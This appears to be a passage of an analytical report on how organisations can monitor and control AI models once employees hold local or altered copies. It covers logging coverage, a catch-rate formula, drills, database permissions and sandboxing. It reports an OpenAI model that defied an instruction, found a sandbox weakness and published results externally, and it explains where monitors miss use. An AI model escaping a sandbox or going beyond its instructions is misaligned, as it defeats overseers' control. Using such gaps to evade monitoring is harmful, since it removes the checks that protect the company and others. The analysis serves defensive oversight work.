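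Coverage and identity are strong here, and the company can check both. For coverage, it can compare the server's token count with the gateway log's. If the server processed 50 million tokens in a week and the log accounts for 46 million, 8% of the tokens bypassed the log. For identity, it can compare the stored hashes with the approved model's hash.

Recognition and response are weaker. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. The paper also cites a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems at scale.

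Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs to know what counts as a problem. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI use in critical infrastructure, one participant described employees using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". The gateway would log this and the hash would match, so the company has to define approved uses as well as approved models.

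It can test both weak premises with a drill. Staff send 50 realistic harmful requests through the gateway without warning the reviewers, then count how many the monitor flags and measure how long someone takes to act. The acceptable delay depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm in a few days. An agent that can delete company files may need only seconds to cause harm.

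### Approved copies on managed laptops

The company then installs a signed, quantized copy on 300 managed laptops so that engineers can work at sites without a connection. Coverage weakens first, because these prompts no longer pass through the gateway. To restore it, the company can require a local runtime that logs every request and sends the log to a central server when the laptop reconnects. It can check those logs against endpoint telemetry. If the telemetry shows that an engineer used the runtime for three hours but the log is empty, the company should investigate.

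Late logs also weaken the premise that someone can respond in time. A record that arrives on Friday can help explain what an agent did on Tuesday, but it arrives too late for anyone to intervene in that action. A monitor on the laptop could respond sooner if the user can't switch it off.

Stopping a model also becomes harder. On the server, an administrator could cancel one employee's key or shut down the model for everyone. With local copies, the administrator has to lock laptops or delete files remotely, and a laptop must be online to receive the command. The company can test how quickly it could reach the copies by ordering the removal of a harmless test file from all 300 laptops. Suppose 240 laptops (80%) have deleted it after an hour and 285 (95%) after a day. That may be fast enough to withdraw a model with a newly discovered flaw, but not to stop an agent that is currently deleting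 files.

Identity is easier to support than the other premises, because the company knows the hash of the file it issued and can check each copy when the runtime starts. But a model can behave differently even when its weights are unchanged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that an AI system's risks can change with its scaffolding (the software and tools around the model) and the setting in which people use it. A model that the company tested as a chat assistant needs another assessment if an engineer connects it to a command line, even though its hash is the same. The company should check the runtime's settings and tools as well as the weights.

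### Altered copies on unmanaged machines

Next, one engineer copies the model to her home computer and fine-tunes it on her own code. Another downloads a version that doesn't refuse requests to a private laptop. The company's test results for the approved model may no longer apply to either copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that when ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, standard evaluations often miss the change. The first engineer may believe she still has the approved model, just one that knows her code better.

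The identity premise fails for these copies, and so do the other four. The company can't log or review the prompts, and it can't delete the files. It may not know the copies exist. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe raised this problem of "not knowing who's using what systems where" and included personal devices in it.

When employees move requests to private machines, the server's log looks as orderly as before. If they move 30% of their requests, alerts may also fall by about 30%, and a manager could mistake the drop for better behaviour. A report on alerts is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the share of requests that still go through the server.

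The best way to restore the argument's premises is to bring employees' use of their own copies back under management. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 systems that employees had set up without their IT department. Once the organisations found these systems, they phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of the IT department or a business unit. An employer has to find a system before it can do any of this, and it usually can't scan an employee's home computer. It has to rely on people to come forward, which they are more likely to do if the company offers them something as useful as their own copy. One participant in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* warned that limited availability "increases the risk of employees using unapproved AI tools". A faster company server might therefore bring more use under oversight than another scanner would.

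The company can also make a narrower claim, that unmanaged machines can't connect to its customer database. A security team can show this by testing, without finding any of the copies. The company has no evidence for the broader claim that employees never use a model harmfully at home.

### What 70% coverage allows

Suppose 70% of the company's model use still passes through a log once staff hold copies, and the monitor detects 90% of the harmful cases there. If harmful cases are equally common in logged and unlogged use, the monitor catches 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of all harmful cases. A better monitor could raise this to 70% at most.

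The true figure is lower if people with something to hide avoid the logs. Let *c* be coverage, *r* the monitor's recall on logged use, and *k* the rate of harmful use outside the logs divided by the rate inside them. Then

share caught = r × c / (c + k(1 − c))

With 70% coverage, the results are:

| Rate of harmful use outside the logs, compared with inside | Caught by a perfect monitor | Caught with 90% recall |
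|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 82% | 74% |
| Equal | 70% | 63% |
| Three times as high | 44% | 39% |
| Ten times as high | 19% | 17% |

The top row is possible if, for instance, the unlogged laptops mostly belong to field engineers drafting routine reports. The lower rows are more plausible for deliberate misuse.

The formula can also help the company decide whether to improve the monitor or log more use. If harmful use is three times as common outside the logs, raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% adds about 4 percentage points to the share of harmful use caught. Raising coverage from 70% to 80% adds about 17 points, if the newly logged use is as risky as the use that remains unlogged. If the only people who agree to move back to the server are those who weren't using the model harmfully, coverage rises but the share caught stays at 39%.

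These figures cover only recognition. If someone responds in time to 80% of the recognised cases and the response works in 95% of those, the original 63% falls to 48%.

The company can't tell from its logs how much harmful use they miss. It could collect incidents found in other ways, such as audits or customer complaints, and check how many also appear in the logs. If 12 out of 20 do, the logs cover roughly 60% of harmful use, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Even this rough estimate requires investigators to know that a model was involved, and the incidents they find may not be typical.

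Very high monitoring coverage makes the problem much smaller. IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents falls outside the company's monitoring. Even if harmful behaviour were ten times as common in the unmonitored traffic, about 99% of that behaviour would still occur in monitored traffic. OpenAI can achieve this coverage because it runs its own models for its own staff. The unmonitored traffic comes mainly from bespoke or local setups, which become more common when employees hold copies.

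### Misuse by a person, unasked action by an agent

A person who misuses a model can choose an unlogged copy, so logs are likely to cover misuse less well than ordinary use. When an agent acts harmfully without being asked, the employee who started it usually had no reason to avoid the logs. These cases should therefore be spread more evenly across logged and unlogged copies, unless the unlogged copies are more prone to such behaviour, for example because someone has altered them. This makes the 63% estimate more realistic for harm by agents than for misuse by people.

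Prompts may not reveal the harm an agent will cause. Someone planning a phishing campaign may reveal the purpose in the prompt, but an employee whose agent later causes damage may have asked only for a faster program. In that case, the evidence is in the agent's actions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use. OpenAI asked a model designed to work for long periods to improve a public benchmark for training small language models, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment in which it was running) and then published its result.

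The tests OpenAI normally ran before deployment had missed this kind of behaviour. After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That is encouraging, but weak evidence about kinds of failure OpenAI hadn't yet encountered.

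OpenAI could partly recover because it had records of the model's actions and could withdraw access centrally. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. This is reasonable for a model's tendencies, since the same weights with the same tools should behave similarly on a server and a laptop. But the model is harder to pause once staff hold copies. OpenAI could pause it by withdrawing access, while the engineering company would have to reach 300 laptops and an unknown number of home computers.

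### Controlling actions when nobody sees the prompts

A local model can delete a customer record only if a program sends a command to the database, and the company can control the database even if it never sees the prompt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that enforced permissions and automatic containment can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to identify each dangerous behaviour.

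Suppose an engineer asks a local agent to tidy up old customer records and it starts deleting current ones. The company has given the agent its own account, which can delete no more than 100 records a day without a second person's approval. The database logs the first 100 deletions under that account and blocks the next one, and an administrator restores the deleted records from a backup.

The same kind of control can limit misuse by a person. Suppose another engineer uses an altered model at home to write a program to copy the entire customer database. The database accepts connections only from managed laptops, so the program fails at home. If she runs it at work, her account can read only the customers on her own projects, and a sudden export of 5,000 records triggers an alert. These controls work the same way whether the engineer, a colleague or a model wrote the program.

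The company may be able to log only 70% of prompts, but it can log nearly every change to the database if staff can reach the data only through it. The records are also safer in the database's logs than on a laptop, where the user might be able to edit them.

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do on the laptop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sandboxing as a way to constrain a system's external actions. The company could run the agent in a virtual machine that contains one project folder and can connect only to an approved store of software packages. If the agent deletes everything it can reach, the engineer loses one working copy of one project. But Canale and Soulis's detector missed an agent running inside a virtual machine, so isolation can also hide an agent from the company's scans. The company can avoid this by supplying the virtual machine and logging the files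 and connections that cross its boundary.

None of these controls is complete. OpenAI's case shows that a persistent agent can find a way out of a sandbox that held earlier models, so a company should test its isolation again when it adopts a more capable model. Many companies also need to set narrower permissions. An agent that uses an employee's account can do everything the employee can, and the log may not show which of them acted. Even permitted actions can cause harm together, so someone still has to check the records for patterns.

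The largest gap is harm that occurs outside the company's systems. Database permissions can't stop an engineer from using a model at home to write phishing emails to strangers, or protect data after someone has legitimately read and copied it. Controls on actions are therefore most useful against agents that damage the company's own files and services and against employees who target the company, and they protect everyone else much less.

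### Can organisations restore oversight?

One view is that organisations can largely restore the oversight that developers lose. They can serve models centrally, allow local copies only on managed devices, and control access to anything valuable. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and downstream deployers as the main places where someone can still check users and monitor use after a release. An organisation also knows its own work better than the developer of a general-purpose model does. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, argues that people who adapt an open model for a specific purpose can give it more targeted safeguards, such as filters for harmful mental health content in a therapy chatbot.

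The opposing view is that oversight will always miss too many copies, so safety has to come from the model itself and from defences outside it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stronger safeguards in the models, societies better able to withstand misuse, and common standards for deciding which models to release. Their examples of outside defences include better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

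Outside defences work regardless of coverage. In Clymer and colleagues' model, expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose harmful use is ten times as common outside the logs, so that the company's monitor catches 17% of it. Even if the company stopped every case it caught, expected harm would fall by only 17%. An outside defence that halved the damage from each successful attempt, monitored or not, would cut expected harm by 50%.

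The evidence for building safety into the model is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports joint research in which removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added later. People can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes, using dozens of examples. But filtering appeared to have little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when developers remove an entire scientific field than when they target a narrow topic or try to shape behaviour such as refusals. They leave open whether it can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive security work. Tse and colleagues add that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it gets from a prompt or a document search.

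Much of the disagreement comes from considering different users. The organisational view is more convincing for accidents and for actions agents take without being asked, because most employees have no reason to hide what they do and the company controls the systems at risk. The other view is more convincing for deliberate misuse by people with their own machines, many of whom have no employer to monitor them. How much each approach can improve safety therefore depends on where serious misuse happens. If most of it involves workplace machines or data, better management could prevent a large share, but nobody has measured this.

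The two sides also disagree about how employees react to monitoring, which they could test. A company could introduce full logging for half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare how much each half uses the server over the next few months. If use stays level in the logged teams, central serving can probably keep coverage high. If it falls by a third while the amount of work stays the same, some of those employees have probably moved to copies the company can't observe. The company would have to tell employees about the logging, but the test is meant to measure how they behave when they know about it.

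AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare, and its mid-2026 estimate for cyber capabilities was 4 to 7 months. An organisation that can repair its systems in three months could finish before comparable open-weight models arrive, but one that needs nine months would still be exposed when they arrive. Monitoring its own staff wouldn't protect it from outsiders using the same models.
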